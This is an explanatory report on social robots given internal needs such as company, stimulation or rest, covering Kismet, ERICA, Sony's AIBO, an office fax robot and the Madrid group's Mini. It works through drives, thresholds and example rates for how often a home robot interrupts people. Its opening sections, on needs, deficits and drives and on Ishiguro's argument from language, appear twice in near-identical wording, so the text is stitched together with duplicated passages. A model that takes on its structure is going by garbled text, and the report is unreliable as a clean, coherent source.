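# Robots with their own needs and desires that start interactions with people

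## What it means for a robot to have its own needs

A smart speaker stays silent until someone says its wake word, then answers and goes quiet again. A robot with its own needs can start an interaction without being asked. For example, its designer might give it an internal variable that rises for as long as the robot is without company. After a day alone in the house, the variable is high enough that the robot looks for a person and starts a conversation.

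Roboticists have built robots with their own needs since the 1990s, some for research and some as companions for the home. Words such as "need" and "desire" describe how these robots work and do not imply that they feel anything. A reactive robot has no internal needs and acts only in response to a command or an event. A robot initiates an interaction when it starts one that the person did not request.

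### Needs, deficits and drives

A robot's need is an internal variable, such as battery charge, that the designer builds the robot to keep within a target range. The deficit is how far the need is from its target. A thermostat is about the simplest device with something like a need. If it is set to 20 °C and the room cools to 17 °C, the deficit is three degrees, and the thermostat turns the heating on until the room is warm again. Keeping internal variables within bounds by acting whenever they drift is called homeostasis. The physiologist Walter Cannon coined the word in the 1920s for the way bodies hold their temperature, blood sugar and salt steady.

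A lizard also regulates its temperature, largely by moving between sun and shade. But it must eat, drink and avoid hawks too, so it has to weigh one need against another, which a thermostat never does. A robot can do this using drives. A drive is a number, computed from the deficit, that represents how urgent it is to satisfy a need. Putting all deficits on one scale, where 0 means satisfied and 1 means fully unmet, lets the robot compare a shortage of company with a shortage of charge.

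The lizard's behavior also depends on what it perceives. A cold lizard heads for a patch of sun, but if a hawk is circling, it stays under its stone even though it is still cold. Motivation is the drive combined with what the robot perceives, and the robot uses it to choose what to do. With the same drive for company, a robot might approach someone reading a magazine but not someone asleep on the sofa.

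Authors use these terms differently. In the psychologist Clark Hull's theory of the 1940s, "drive" was a general push to which every unmet bodily need contributed, while some roboticists use the word for the internal variable itself. The meaning of "desire" varies even more. Many software agents follow the belief-desire-intention model, which grew out of the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of practical reasoning. *A study of interactive robot architecture through the practical implementation*, by Minato, Sakai and colleagues, describes such an agent as using its beliefs and desires to pick a goal, taking a plan for that goal from a library, and carrying the plan out. A desire of that kind need not build up over time as hunger does. Minato and colleagues themselves use "desire" for a standing tendency that steers a whole conversation. From here on, "need", "deficit", "drive" and "motivation"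 keep the meanings given above. "Desire" refers more loosely to whatever pushes a robot towards an outcome, and appears mostly where authors use it themselves.

### Bodily, social and epistemic needs

Bodily needs concern the robot's hardware, such as its charge, its temperature and the wear on its joints. A robot vacuum cleaner serves a bodily need when it stops work and returns to its dock because its battery is low. Social needs concern contact with others. Kismet, the expressive robot head that Cynthia Breazeal built at MIT in the late 1990s, had a need for company. Epistemic needs concern knowledge. The designer builds in a reward for learning or exploring, such as novelty, surprise or growing competence, and roboticists call this intrinsic motivation. Minato and colleagues cite a 2018 robot by Moulin-Frier and co-workers whose intrinsic motivation enabled it to learn while actively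 interacting with people.

Any of these needs can lead a robot to approach a person. A robot with a low battery needs somebody to open a closed door between it and its charger, and a robot that lacks novelty may ask what an unfamiliar object is called. Minato and colleagues draw on a study that traced conversation in the home to desires for knowledge, empathy, pleasant experience, avoidance of discomfort, approval, and starting and keeping up communication. The desire for knowledge is epistemic and most of the others are social, but a single human conversation can involve all of them.

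### Ishiguro's argument from language

Hiroshi Ishiguro, a roboticist at Osaka University known for androids that closely resemble people, argues that robots need intentions and desires of their own to converse with people. Ishiguro (2022), in *Studies on intelligent systems for dialogue toward a human-machine symbiotic society*, starts from the smart speaker, which he thinks has fallen short of people's expectations. He argues that language is always ambiguous, and that anyone who interprets words without their context will often get them badly wrong. People cope by inferring what the other person intends and desires. A machine that converses therefore has to infer its user's intentions and desires, and the user has to infer the machine's. In his slides for a talk, 石黒, *人と関わるロボットの研究開発* ("Research and development of robots that interact with people"), he concludes that language is usable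 because both sides have intentions and desires.

Ishiguro's argument supports machines whose goals people can recognize, but it does not yet support machines with needs that nobody asked them to serve. It is hard to dispute that a person needs to know what a talking machine is trying to do in order to understand it. But the machine may be trying to do only what the user asked. A driver who hears "turn left" from a navigation system easily infers the aim behind the words, and that aim is the driver's own.

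There is also some evidence that the appearance of intention affects how people respond to an agent. *Development and evaluation of an interaction model for an artificial agent* (Ohmoto, 2019) reports experiments in which people's attitudes in the interaction improved, without their being aware of it, when the agent was designed to seem to have a will of its own. This gives some support to Ishiguro's case for robots that people can treat as partners, but it leaves open whether a robot must have desires in any deeper sense than behaving as if it had them.

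Minato and colleagues, Ishiguro among them, offer a narrower argument that I find stronger on its own ground.

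## What it means for a robot to have its own needs

A robot with its own needs can start an interaction without being asked. For example, its designer might give it an internal variable that rises for as long as the robot is without company. After a day alone in the house, the variable is high enough that the robot looks for a person and starts a conversation. A smart speaker, by contrast, stays silent until someone says its wake word, and goes quiet again after it answers.

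Roboticists have built robots with their own needs and desires since the 1990s, some as research platforms and some as home companions. A reactive robot, by contrast, has no internal needs and acts only in response to a command or an event. An initiation is a robot's act of starting an interaction that the person did not request. The words "need" and "desire" describe how these robots work and do not imply that they feel anything.

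### Needs, deficits and drives

A thermostat is about the simplest device with something like a need. If it is set to 20 °C, it switches the heating on when the room cools to 17 °C and off once the room is warm again. A robot's need is an internal variable, such as battery charge, that its designer builds it to keep within a target range. The deficit is how far the variable is from its target, like the three missing degrees in the room. Homeostasis means keeping internal variables within bounds by acting whenever they drift. The physiologist Walter Cannon coined the word in the 1920s for the way bodies hold their temperature, blood sugar and salt steady.

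A lizard also regulates its temperature, largely by moving between sun and shade. But it must eat, drink and avoid hawks too, so it has to weigh its needs against each other, which a thermostat never does. A robot can do this using drives. A drive is a number that measures how urgent it is to satisfy a need, and the robot computes it from the deficit. Putting all deficits on one scale, where 0 means satisfied and 1 means fully unmet, lets the robot compare a shortage of company with a shortage of charge.

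The lizard's behavior also depends on what it perceives. A cold lizard heads for a patch of sun, but if a hawk is circling, it stays under its stone even though it is still cold. In a robot, motivation is the drive combined with what the robot perceives, and the robot uses it to choose what to do. With the same drive for company, a robot might approach someone reading a magazine but not someone asleep on the sofa.

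Authors do not agree on this vocabulary. In the psychologist Clark Hull's theory of the 1940s, drive was a general push to which every unmet bodily need contributed, while some roboticists use "drive" for the internal variable itself. The meaning of "desire" varies even more. Many software agents follow the belief-desire-intention model, which grew out of the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of practical reasoning. *A study of interactive robot architecture through the practical implementation*, by Minato, Sakai and colleagues, describes such an agent as using its beliefs and desires to pick a goal, taking a plan for that goal from a library, and carrying the plan out. A desire of that kind need not build up over time as hunger does. The paper itself uses "desire" for a standing tendency that steers a whole conversation. From here on, need, deficit, drive and motivation keep the meanings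 given above. "Desire" is used more loosely for whatever pushes a robot towards an outcome, and appears mostly where authors use it themselves.

### Bodily, social and epistemic needs

Bodily needs concern the robot's hardware, such as its charge, its temperature and the wear on its joints. A robot vacuum cleaner serves a bodily need when it stops work and returns to its dock because its battery is low. Social needs concern contact with others. Kismet, the expressive robot head that Cynthia Breazeal built at MIT in the late 1990s, had a need for company. Epistemic needs concern knowledge. The designer builds in a reward for learning or exploring, based for example on novelty, surprise or growing competence, and roboticists call this intrinsic motivation. Minato and colleagues point to a 2018 robot by Moulin-Frier and co-workers whose intrinsic motivation enabled it to learn while actively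 interacting with people.

Any of these needs can lead a robot to approach a person. A robot with a low battery on the wrong side of a closed door needs somebody to open it, and a robot that needs novelty may ask what an unfamiliar object is called. Minato and colleagues draw on a study that traced conversation in the home to desires for knowledge, empathy, pleasant experience, avoidance of discomfort, approval, and starting and keeping up communication. The desire for knowledge is epistemic and most of the others are social, but a single conversation between people can involve all of them.

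### Ishiguro's argument from language

Hiroshi Ishiguro, a roboticist at Osaka University known for his humanlike androids, bases his case for such robots on how language works. Ishiguro (2022), in *Studies on intelligent systems for dialogue toward a human-machine symbiotic society*, starts with the smart speaker, which in his view has not met people's expectations. He argues that language is always ambiguous, and that anyone who interprets words without their context will often get them badly wrong. People manage by inferring what the other person intends and desires. A machine that converses with people therefore has to infer its user's intentions and desires, and the user has to infer the machine's. In the slides of his talk *人と関わるロボットの研究開発* ("Research and development of robots that interact with people"), Ishiguro (石黒) says more bluntly that language is usable because both sides have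 intentions and desires.

The first half of Ishiguro's argument is hard to dispute, though the second half proves less than he wants. To understand a talking machine, a person needs to know what it is trying to do, but that may be only what the user asked. For example, a driver who hears "turn left" from a navigation system easily infers its aim, which is the driver's own. The argument therefore supports machines whose goals people can recognize, but not yet machines with needs that nobody asked them to serve.

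There is also some evidence that a robot's apparent intentions affect how people respond to it. Ohmoto (2019) reports in *Development and evaluation of an interaction model for an artificial agent* that people's attitudes improved, without their noticing, when they interacted with an agent designed to seem to have a will of its own. This supports the case for robots that people can treat as partners, but it leaves open whether a robot must have desires in any deeper sense than behaving as if it does.

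Minato and colleagues, including Ishiguro, make a narrower argument that holds up better. When someone asks a machine for a train time, the request determines what the machine should say next. Small talk contains no such request, so the robot needs an internal reason to speak. People chatting also exchange opinions and preferences more than facts, so a robot with no preferences has little to contribute.

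### What ERICA implemented

Ishiguro pursued the idea in a project funded by ERATO, a programme of the Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST). According to JST's *ISHIGURO Symbiotic Human-Robot Interaction*, the project ran from July 2014 to March 2020 and was extended to March 2021. One of its aims was to develop a hierarchical model of desire, intention and behaviour. Its main platform was ERICA, an android in the form of a seated young woman, with 44 degrees of freedom in the upper body and a network of cameras, depth sensors and microphones around it.

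Minato and colleagues describe the fullest version of a robot with its own needs. Their robot, ERICA, sits in a laboratory lounge and talks with visitors it has never met. The team gave it personal desires for approval and a good relationship with the visitor, and social desires to follow the norms of a first meeting, such as both sides speaking about the same amount. ERICA uses a few numbers to turn these desires into behaviour.

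| Internal variable | What changes it | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| ERICA's liking for the visitor (−1 to 1) | Rises by 0.1 when both like a topic; falls by 0.1 when ERICA likes it and the visitor seems not to | How personal ERICA's topics become |
| Visitor's liking for ERICA, as ERICA estimates it | Compliment +0.05; question +0.02; ignored question −0.05; contemptuous remark −0.2 | How ERICA balances the initiative |
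| Priority of self over visitor (−1 to 1) | Moves in steps of 0.1 according to who has been choosing the topics | Whose level of openness guides the next topic, and how long ERICA waits |

The waiting rule shows the style of the whole. After a topic ends, ERICA stays silent for a time

T = H − C × S

where H is how long the visitor took to speak in the previous silence, S is ERICA's priority for itself, and C is a constant that the designers chose. The higher S is, the sooner ERICA speaks up. In trials the team saw some visitors and ERICA move from shallow topics to more personal ones. One man gave short answers and took out his smartphone, and ERICA stopped opening new topics.

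However, ERICA is a borderline case under the definitions above. Minato and colleagues write that "there was no explicit variable called desire"; they hard-coded the desires into the rules that govern the other variables. Its need for company doesn't grow while the lounge is empty. ERICA starts talking in response to an event, when its sensors detect a person. Its desires affect how it continues a conversation much more than why it starts one.

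The test results are encouraging but limited. ERICA could keep a first conversation going for about ten minutes. The team told 25 people that the android might be autonomous or remotely controlled, let them talk with it, and asked which they thought it was. It was always autonomous, but 12 of the 25 felt to some degree that a person was operating it. The team acknowledges that nobody talked with a remotely controlled ERICA for comparison. Nobody talked with a version without desires either, so the experiment cannot show how much the desires contributed.

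In their final evaluation, *ERATO 石黒共生ヒューマンロボットインタラクションプロジェクト 事後評価（最終評価）報告書*, JST's appointed reviewers gave the project an A+ and praised five-minute conversations with hardly any breakdown. They also noted that the demonstrations of desire-based dialogue relied on hand-written scenarios in limited situations, and that how to design an android's desires for changing situations remained unsolved. A successor project on robots with intentions and desires ended in March 2024 with an A−. Its entry in KAKEN, the Japanese database of research grants, *人間機械共生社会を目指した対話知能システム学* (2025), records a delay in part of the research. Ishiguro's attention had meanwhile shifted to remotely operated avatars. He named them as the next thing to look forward to in *The Blurring of the Boundaries between Humans and Robots*, an interview by Jiang, Cheng and Ishiguro (2022).

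### Coherence without scripts, and learning through care

Designers who doubt Ishiguro's argument may still want to give a robot needs, because needs can make its behaviour more coherent. A programmer cannot write down what a household robot should do at every minute of every day. A small set of needs lets the robot choose what to do in situations the programmer never listed, and since deficits change gradually, its choices stay consistent over time. ERICA does this only in part. Its designers wrote 80 scripts on 25 topics, and its internal variables determine which script comes next.

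Minato and colleagues also claimed that chatbots lose track of a conversation after 10 to 30 turns because they have no underlying motivation. That claim is weaker now, since chatbots built on large language models stay on a subject for far longer without anything like ERICA's desires. But a system that replies well to every message still needs some reason to speak unprompted.

Human infants suggest another reason to give a robot needs. When a hungry baby cries, a parent tries milk, then a blanket, then rocking, and the baby gradually learns which of its actions bring which kind of help. A robot with a need that only people can satisfy has a reason to stay near them, and it can learn which of its actions worked by detecting when the need decreases. People also have a reason to respond. Ishiguro's slides use the phrase "social nurturing robotics" for ibuki, a child-like android on wheels.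 JST's *Improvement of humanlike conversations in humanoid robots* (2018) presents ibuki as a robot that builds closeness by moving along beside a person. By the final evaluation, the team had got as far as a pilot experiment on walking hand in hand, which does not show that the robot learned anything from being cared for.

### Whose needs are they?

A robot's need for company can reasonably be called its own in a modest sense, even if a programmer wrote it. The need is a variable inside the robot. Its value depends on what has happened to that robot, and it determines what the robot does when nobody is giving orders. Two identical companion robots in different homes will soon behave differently. One in a busy family will seldom seek anyone out, while one whose owner works nights will go looking for company every evening. Neither is following an instruction from its owner. This also distinguishes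 a need from a mission, which is a goal the robot adopts from a user while it is in use.

A robot doesn't choose its needs, but that alone doesn't mean they aren't its own, since no animal chose its hunger. Unlike evolution, though, a manufacturer has plans for what it makes and can change a need's target range with a software update. A need can therefore operate as the robot's own and still serve the company that programmed it.

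Ownership in this sense also comes in degrees. ERICA likes romance novels because someone entered that preference in advance. Minato and colleagues concede that its tastes do not come from experience, so the people who talk with it do not feel that they are real. They want later robots to form values by building models of themselves and others. Such a robot would still start from a designer's choices, but its history would shape more of its preferences.

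None of this bears on whether the robot feels a lack. A functional desire is a state that pushes behaviour towards an outcome, responds to what the robot perceives, and subsides once the outcome arrives. A felt desire also involves an experience, as thirst does for a person. A contact deficit of 0.8 is a functional state, and nothing in its definition implies an experience. Functionalist philosophers of mind hold that a mental state is defined entirely by the role it plays, so a machine with a rich enough organisation would feel, but few of them would consider one number and a rule for lowering it rich enough.

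Ishiguro told Jiang and Cheng that robots can simulate emotion and consciousness to some extent even if nobody really understands them, and that neither emotion nor autonomy has a clear definition. ERICA has a variable named "pleasure", which rises when the visitor smiles and helps to set the android's expression. The name describes what the designers modelled and does not show that ERICA feels pleasure. Visitors who thought a person was operating ERICA were judging its behaviour, and would have reached the same verdict whether or not it felt anything. Whether an unmet need could ever matter morally depends largely on whether the robot has feelings. An engineer can build the robot without answering that question, by specifying a need, measuring its deficit and checking whether the robot acts to reduce it.

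## Choosing the needs and how they change over time

A designer who gives a robot a need has to decide what the variable measures, what range counts as satisfied, how fast the variable drifts out of that range, what brings it back, and whether the robot can have too much of what it needs as well as too little. The hardware determines most of these choices for a battery, but the designer has to make them up for a need for company, and they affect the people who live with the robot. Kismet, the robot head from MIT, is a good first example because its designers published their answers to all of these questions.

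### What Kismet needed

Cynthia Breazeal wanted her robot, Kismet, to be able to learn from people as an infant learns from a parent. Her doctoral thesis, *Sociable Machines* (Breazeal, 2000), derives three needs from that aim. A social need draws the robot to people, who can teach it. A need for stimulation draws it to toys and other objects, which it can learn about. The third need, fatigue, lets it shut out the world for a while. Breazeal calls these variables "drives", but they are needs in the sense used in this report. She also labels parts of their scales with words like "lonely" and "bored", without claiming that Kismet feels anything.

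An earlier version of Kismet had a fourth need, for security. In *Regulating Human-Robot Interaction using “emotions”, “drives” and facial expressions*, Breazeal tied it to whether the robot's predictions about its own actions came true. If they always did, the variable drifted towards an end labelled "secure", which meant that the robot was no longer learning and should look for surprises. But the robot in her first tests did not yet learn predictions, and later versions have only the other three needs. A robot can act sensibly on a need only if it has a signal to measure.

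Kismet used faces to detect company. *Infant-like Social Interactions between a Robot and a Human Caretaker*, by Breazeal and Scassellati, describes software that compared the brightness of small patches of the camera image, since eyes, for example, are usually darker than the skin around them. If enough of 23 such comparisons matched the pattern expected of a face, the software counted that part of the image as a face. A plush toy cow passed the test, so holding it up satisfied Kismet's social need just as a person did.

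The detector could also miss real people, and found only 34 of the 48 faces in a standard set of photographs. Three of the 16 people went undetected in every lighting condition, including one with a full beard and one with dark-rimmed glasses. Breazeal and Scassellati argue that photographs are a harsh test, because people in front of a robot move about and try to be seen. In live trials, the robot managed to look at a face and capture a close image of the eye 94% of the time. A home robot still needs testing with the people who will live with it, because an owner whom the detector misses could sit with the robot all evening without reducing its need for company.

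### Too little and too much

Each of Kismet's needs runs on a scale from −2000 to +2000, with a target range around the middle. Positive values mean too little stimulation and negative values mean too much. When nobody is there, the social need drifts up to the lonely end. A person's face brings it back down, but if the face moves too much or comes too close, the need falls past the target range towards the asocial end.

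| Need | Too little | Too much | What satisfies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social | "Lonely": sadness | "Asocial": disgust, then anger | A face moving gently |
| Stimulation | "Bored": sadness | "Confused": fear, sometimes with anger | Another object moving gently |
| Fatigue (a need for rest) | "Exhausted": tiredness, then anger | No such state | Sleep |

Breazeal made the scale two-sided because Kismet was supposed to learn, and it could not process faces and toys that moved too fast. If the scale had measured only loneliness, the robot would have kept inviting a person who was already overwhelming its cameras. A one-sided scale, from satisfied to unmet, is enough for a home robot if an excess does no harm. But a robot surrounded by five shouting children may be unable to tell what any of them wants, and a limit on company would give it a reason to withdraw.

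### From the need to the face

Breazeal and Scassellati used one simple rule throughout Kismet's control system. Every need, emotion, behaviour and facial expression has an activation level x, which is a weighted sum of its inputs:

x = w₁i₁ + w₂i₂ + … + wₙiₙ + b

Each i is an input, each w is the weight on that input, and b is a constant. An input with a positive weight raises the activation and one with a negative weight lowers it. The component becomes active when x exceeds a threshold.

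The main inputs to the behaviour "socialize" are the social need and the intensity of any face in view. Suppose, for illustration, that the need has a weight of 0.3, the face has a weight of 1, b is zero and the threshold is 1000. If the robot is lonely, with its need at 1500, and no face is in view, the total is only 450 and the behaviour stays inactive. If a face appears with an intensity of 700, the total rises to 1150 and the robot starts to socialize. While active, the behaviour lowers the need by feeding back into it with a negative weight. But a face with an intensity of 1700 keeps the behaviour active even when the need is at zero, so a person can give the robot too much company.

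Kismet therefore could not satisfy its social need by itself, and it used its facial expressions to get a person to act. A need in its target range activated interest or happiness, and a need outside the range activated one of the negative emotions in the table. The person could tell roughly what was wrong from the expression. Sadness meant that Kismet needed more interaction, while disgust or fear meant that it needed less.

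*Emotion and sociable humanoid robots* (Breazeal, 2003) describes a later version of the robot whose facial expressions reflect its needs more finely. Too little and too much stimulation both count as unpleasant, but too little is low in arousal and produces boredom and eventually sorrow, while too much is high in arousal and produces distress. The robot combines these values with others, such as whether a stimulus is worth approaching, and blends its expression from nine basic facial postures. Emotions fade within seconds but needs change more slowly, so an unmet need affects the robot's expression for a long time, much as a mood does.

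The later version also set a lower threshold for showing an emotion than for acting on it. If someone shook a toy close to its face, Kismet looked fearful before it closed its eyes and turned away. This gave the person a chance to stop. The same order would suit a robot that approaches people, since they can ignore a look from across the room more easily than a robot standing next to them.

### The face and toy sessions

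In Breazeal's first tests, a person moved sliders on a screen to simulate how much face or toy the robot was seeing. Breazeal and Scassellati then connected the cameras and recorded the robot's needs and emotions while an experimenter interacted with it.

In the session with a human face, Kismet started out lonely, with a sad expression. After ten seconds the experimenter faced it and moved her head slightly, as people do in conversation. The social need returned to its target range, and Kismet's face showed interest and happiness. At 60 seconds she began swaying from side to side. The need fell towards −1800, and the robot's expression changed to disgust and then to disgust mixed with anger. She turned away until the need recovered, and when she faced Kismet again, it looked happy. She then turned away for 35 seconds, and the need drifted back to the lonely end and Kismet looked sad again.

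The session with the toy cow went the same way, except that Kismet became lonely when the experimenter showed it the cow's back, although the toy was still in front of it. A waving hand and a Slinky, which have no face, affected the need for stimulation instead. Small movements produced interest and large ones produced fear.

Breazeal and Scassellati also recorded what happened when the person ignored the signals. In one session, the experimenter kept swinging the cow after Kismet's face showed disgust and anger. The social need reached its limit after about 30 seconds, and the robot went into an emergency sleep that returned all its needs to their target ranges. In another session, someone kept playing with Kismet when its fatigue was high. Play has a negative weight on sleep, so the robot could not fall asleep normally. Its anger climbed to 1800 out of 2000 before fatigue neared its maximum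 and forced the robot to sleep.

These sessions were demonstrations rather than controlled trials. The experimenter knew how the robot worked and what she was supposed to do next. Breazeal and Scassellati plotted individual runs of a few minutes at most, and they did not compare Kismet with a robot whose face was unconnected to its needs. The plots are good evidence that the control system worked as its designers intended, but they provide little evidence about whether a stranger would notice a sad robot and come over to it.

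Breazeal later tested whether people could read Kismet's face. Seventeen people, most of them 12-year-olds, looked at pictures of seven expressions and chose the best label for each from ten words. They were right 83% of the time for sorrow and 47% for fear, compared with 10% for guessing. Seven people who watched videos did slightly better on average. In another experiment, five women spoke to a version of Kismet that responded to tone of voice, to praise, scold or soothe it or to get its attention. They kept rephrasing until the robot's expression changed as they wanted, and several felt guilty when a scolding made it look sad.

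So people can read such a face and adjust what they do, at least when an experimenter has seated them in front of it. The guilt suggests that expressing a need can strongly influence people as well as inform them. But none of these three tests started with a lonely robot and a person busy with something else, which is the usual situation in a home.

### Different needs for different robots

Sony's robot dog AIBO had a control system much like Kismet's but a different reason for having needs. Arkin's *Moving Up the Food Chain* describes a model that his group at Georgia Tech developed with Sony from studies of dog behaviour. The robot regulates variables such as hunger and thirst within ranges set by its designers, and its "pleasantness" is high while these variables stay in range. Its arousal depends on a daily rhythm and unexpected events, and its confidence depends on how sure it is of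 what it perceives. These three values place the robot in one of six basic emotional states, which help select its behaviour.

Breazeal chose needs that would lead people to teach Kismet. Arkin and Sony wanted to give AIBO's owner "the illusion of life", and thirst has little other use in a robot dog that never drinks. That is a good reason to give a toy a need, because people buy toys to be entertained. In a robot meant to help around the house, a need that only makes it seem alive takes up people's time for no practical purpose, so the designer should have a good case for including it.

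Needs also changed in different ways in Arkin's other robots. A six-legged robot modelled on the praying mantis had a hunger that grew steadily, twice as fast as its sex drive. Hunger dropped to zero when the robot reached a coloured object that stood for prey, and sex drive did the same when it reached one that stood for a mate. Its fear jumped to a high value when a "predator" came into view and dropped to zero when the predator left. An instant reset is reasonable for plugging into a charger, but it works badly when the need is for company, because a passing "hello" would satisfy that need as fully as an hour of conversation.

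A robot's attraction to a person can also depend on distance rather than time. In another of Arkin's projects, the robot's attraction to an "attachment object" depended on its distance from the object and on a comfort level that the experimenters set. The attraction was zero close to the object and grew to a maximum further away. In the physical test, which used a tree as the object, the robot stayed closer on average when the experimenters lowered its comfort level. A home robot that followed this rule would follow people from room to room, while one whose need grew with time would visit them periodically.

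### Rates for an office robot

Stoytchev and Arkin's *Combining Deliberation, Reactivity, and Motivation in the Context of a Behavior-Based Robot Architecture* gives the exact numbers used in a robot that fetched faxes in an office. The robot had no arm, so it had to ask somebody to take the fax from the machine and place it on top of the robot. Its four variables ranged from 0 to 1 and all started at 0.5.

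| Variable | Change every 10 seconds | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Curiosity | +0.045 | Above 0.4, the robot attended to loud sounds |
| Homesickness | +0.040 | At 0.76, it could trigger a return to the charging station |
| Frustration | −0.035 | At 0.75, it led the robot to change its plan |
| Anger | −0.030 | At 0.75, it led the robot to complain aloud |

Curiosity and homesickness behave like needs, because they grow until the robot does something about them. Frustration and anger are more like a memory of recent trouble, because they rise when something goes wrong, such as finding nobody to help, and then fade.

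The rates make sense only in relation to what reduces each variable. Every sound that the robot attended to lowered its curiosity by 0.015. Three such sounds in ten seconds exactly cancelled the growth, so curiosity fell only if sounds came faster. A person could get the robot's attention by clapping once or twice when its curiosity was high enough, but if they clapped continually, it soon stopped responding. If they kept going, the robot's anger rose until it told them to stop pestering it.

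Stoytchev and Arkin also designed their system so that a variable can follow a daily cycle instead of a straight line, much as hunger in animals peaks at certain times of day. The rates they list for their experiments are all constant, so their ten trials do not show how well such a cycle works. A daily cycle would be useful in a home robot, because a need for company that keeps growing overnight will lead the robot to seek people out while they are asleep.

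### How one number sets the interruptions

Consider a home robot with a single social need, whose deficit runs from 0 to 1. The designer has made the following choices:

- The deficit grows by 0.10 an hour while the robot is alone.
- It falls by 0.60 an hour during conversation.
- The robot approaches someone when the deficit reaches 0.50.
- It ends the conversation when the deficit is back at 0.20.

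At 17:00 the deficit is 0.20 and the robot is alone. It has 0.30 to go, which takes three hours, so at 20:00 it looks for someone to talk to. If the person is willing, the deficit falls by 0.30 in half an hour, and at 20:30 the robot leaves them in peace. The time from one approach to the next is

0.30 / 0.10 + 0.30 / 0.60 = 3.5 hours

In a 14-hour day from 06:30 to 20:30 that starts with the deficit at 0.20, the robot therefore makes four approaches, at 09:30, 13:00, 16:30 and 20:00. If the designer doubles the growth rate to 0.20 an hour, the robot reaches the threshold after only an hour and a half alone, the cycle shortens to two hours, and the robot makes seven approaches in the same day.

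With the two limits fixed at 0.20 and 0.50, the growth rate sets how often the robot disturbs people. The rate at which conversation reduces the deficit matters much less. Doubling that rate would cut each conversation to 15 minutes, but the robot would still start four a day. A company that earns money from the time people spend with its robot therefore has a motive to raise the growth rate, a problem discussed in a later section.

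The limits have an effect of their own, as the table shows.

| Growth per hour | Approach at | Approaches in 14 hours | Length of each | Total conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.50 | 4 | 30 minutes | 2 hours |
| 0.20 | 0.50 | 7 | 30 minutes | 3.5 hours |
| 0.10 | 0.80 | 2 | 1 hour | 2 hours |
| 0.10 | 0.25 | 24 | 5 minutes | 2 hours |

At a given growth rate, the robot asks for the same two hours of company a day, and the distance between the limits determines how long each visit lasts. Two one-hour conversations and 24 five-minute ones satisfy the need equally well, but very few people would find them equally pleasant. A designer can therefore use the growth rate to set the total amount of company, then choose limits that give visits of a reasonable length.

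Rates from laboratory robots are a poor guide to either choice. Kismet drifted from happy to sad in roughly half a minute, which suited a session of a few minutes. The fax robot's homesickness grew by 0.04 every ten seconds, or 14.4 an hour, 144 times as fast as the deficit in this example.

The robot also needs a rule for the night, because if the deficit kept growing after 20:30, it would reach 0.50 at 23:30 and the robot would set off to find someone. The simplest daily rhythm sets the growth rate to zero until 06:30. The deficit is then still 0.20 in the morning, and the robot first approaches someone at 09:30.

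### Signs of bad settings

A robot that makes constant demands may have too high a growth rate, or limits that are too close together, as in the last row of the table. Faulty sensing can also be the cause. If the deficit keeps growing while somebody is talking to the robot, the robot is not detecting that person, and a lower growth rate would only hide the fault. The designer can tell these cases apart by plotting the deficit over a day next to a record of when people were with the robot.

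Long inactivity is easier to overlook, because people are unlikely to complain about a robot that sits quietly. At a growth rate of 0.01 an hour, the example robot would need 30 waking hours alone to reach its threshold, so it would approach someone about once every two days and otherwise seem to be switched off. The robot would also stay inactive if the wrong things reduced its need. A toy cow satisfied Kismet's need for company, and a newsreader on a television that is on all day might do the same for a home robot with a similar detector.

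Some needs cannot be met in the home where the robot ends up. The example robot has to spend one hour in seven in conversation to keep its deficit steady. If its owner has only one hour a day for it, that hour removes 0.60 from the deficit, while 13 hours alone add 1.30. The deficit soon starts reaching its maximum of 1 every day and stays above the threshold most of the time, so the robot is nearly always ready to interrupt. Choosing better moments to interrupt will not fix this, because the household does not have enough time to meet the need. The designer has to lower the growth rate to suit the household.

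Since a designer cannot foresee every household, the robot also needs a way to give up. Kismet had an emergency sleep, and Stoytchev and Arkin's robot could abandon a delivery. In one run, it reached the fax room and found nobody there. After about 110 seconds its frustration and anger jumped, and it went to wait in the corridor. Nobody came past. At about 170 seconds its homesickness began to rise faster than usual, and the robot went back to its charging station without the fax. It abandoned the delivery in this way in three of the ten trials. In four others it found someone to help it, and in the remaining three it lost track of its position.

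A robot that gives up on an unmet need stops bothering people, but giving up can also hide a bad setting. When Kismet woke from its emergency sleep, all its needs were back in range even though nobody had satisfied them, and the cycle could start again. A home robot that resets itself this way should record how often it gives up. If it gives up on company most evenings, its need for company is set too high for that home.

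## Deciding which need to act on

At 20:00 the home robot in the example has been alone for three hours, and its social deficit has reached 0.50. Suppose its battery has also run down, and its energy deficit is 0.54. The robot can't look for company and sit on its charger at the same time, so it needs a rule for choosing between them.

### The threshold and the bonus

A group at Universidad Carlos III de Madrid, whose members include María Malfaz, Miguel Ángel Salichs and Marcos Maroto-Gómez, has developed a simple rule for this choice. Maroto-Gómez, Castro-González and colleagues (2018), in *A Bio-inspired Motivational Decision Making System for Social Robots*, compute a motivation M for each need:

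M = 0 if D < L

M = D + w if D ≥ L

Here D is the drive, L is a threshold, and w is a bonus that the robot adds when it perceives something relevant to the need. The robot acts on the need with the highest motivation. In the Madrid robots, the drive equals the deficit, and the home robot can use the same simplification. Suppose both its needs have a threshold of 0.50 and seeing a person adds 0.20 to its motivation for company.

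| Situation at 20:00 | Motivation for company | Motivation for energy | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0.50 | 0.54 | Goes to charge |
| Someone enters | 0.50 + 0.20 = 0.70 | 0.54 | Approaches them |

Neither deficit changes when the person walks in. The bonus reflects the chance to interact with someone who may be gone in an hour, when the charger will still be there.

No stimulus can make the robot act on a drive below the threshold L. At 18:00 the social deficit was only 0.30, so the motivation for company was zero and the robot would have ignored a visitor. Maroto-Gómez and colleagues took the idea of adding drive and stimulus from the ethologist Konrad Lorenz, but in his model a well-fed animal may still eat if the food is tempting enough. Their threshold suits a companion robot, which would otherwise have a reason to interrupt people whenever it saw them.

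Adding the bonus also works better here than multiplying by it. If the robot multiplied its drive by the strength of the stimulus, its motivation would always be zero in an empty room, and it would never go looking for anyone, however strong its need for company.

Kismet's behaviours competed with one another directly. The Madrid group instead follows the cognitive scientist Christian Balkenius, who argued that a robot will behave incoherently unless it settles on one motivation before it picks an action. If no drive reaches its threshold, the robot has no motivation to act on, and a well-tuned home robot should spend much of its day in that state.

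### How Mini used the rule

The group tested the rule on Mini, a desktop robot with animated eyes and a tablet for playing games. Mini had two needs, one for interaction and one for rest.

| | Interaction | Rest |
|---|---|---|
| Growth every 5 seconds | 1 point | 0.8 points |
| Maximum | 90 | 100 |
| Threshold | 20 | 10 |
| Bonus of 5 points | When Mini detects a person | When Mini is alone |
| What satisfies it | Playing a game | Sleeping |

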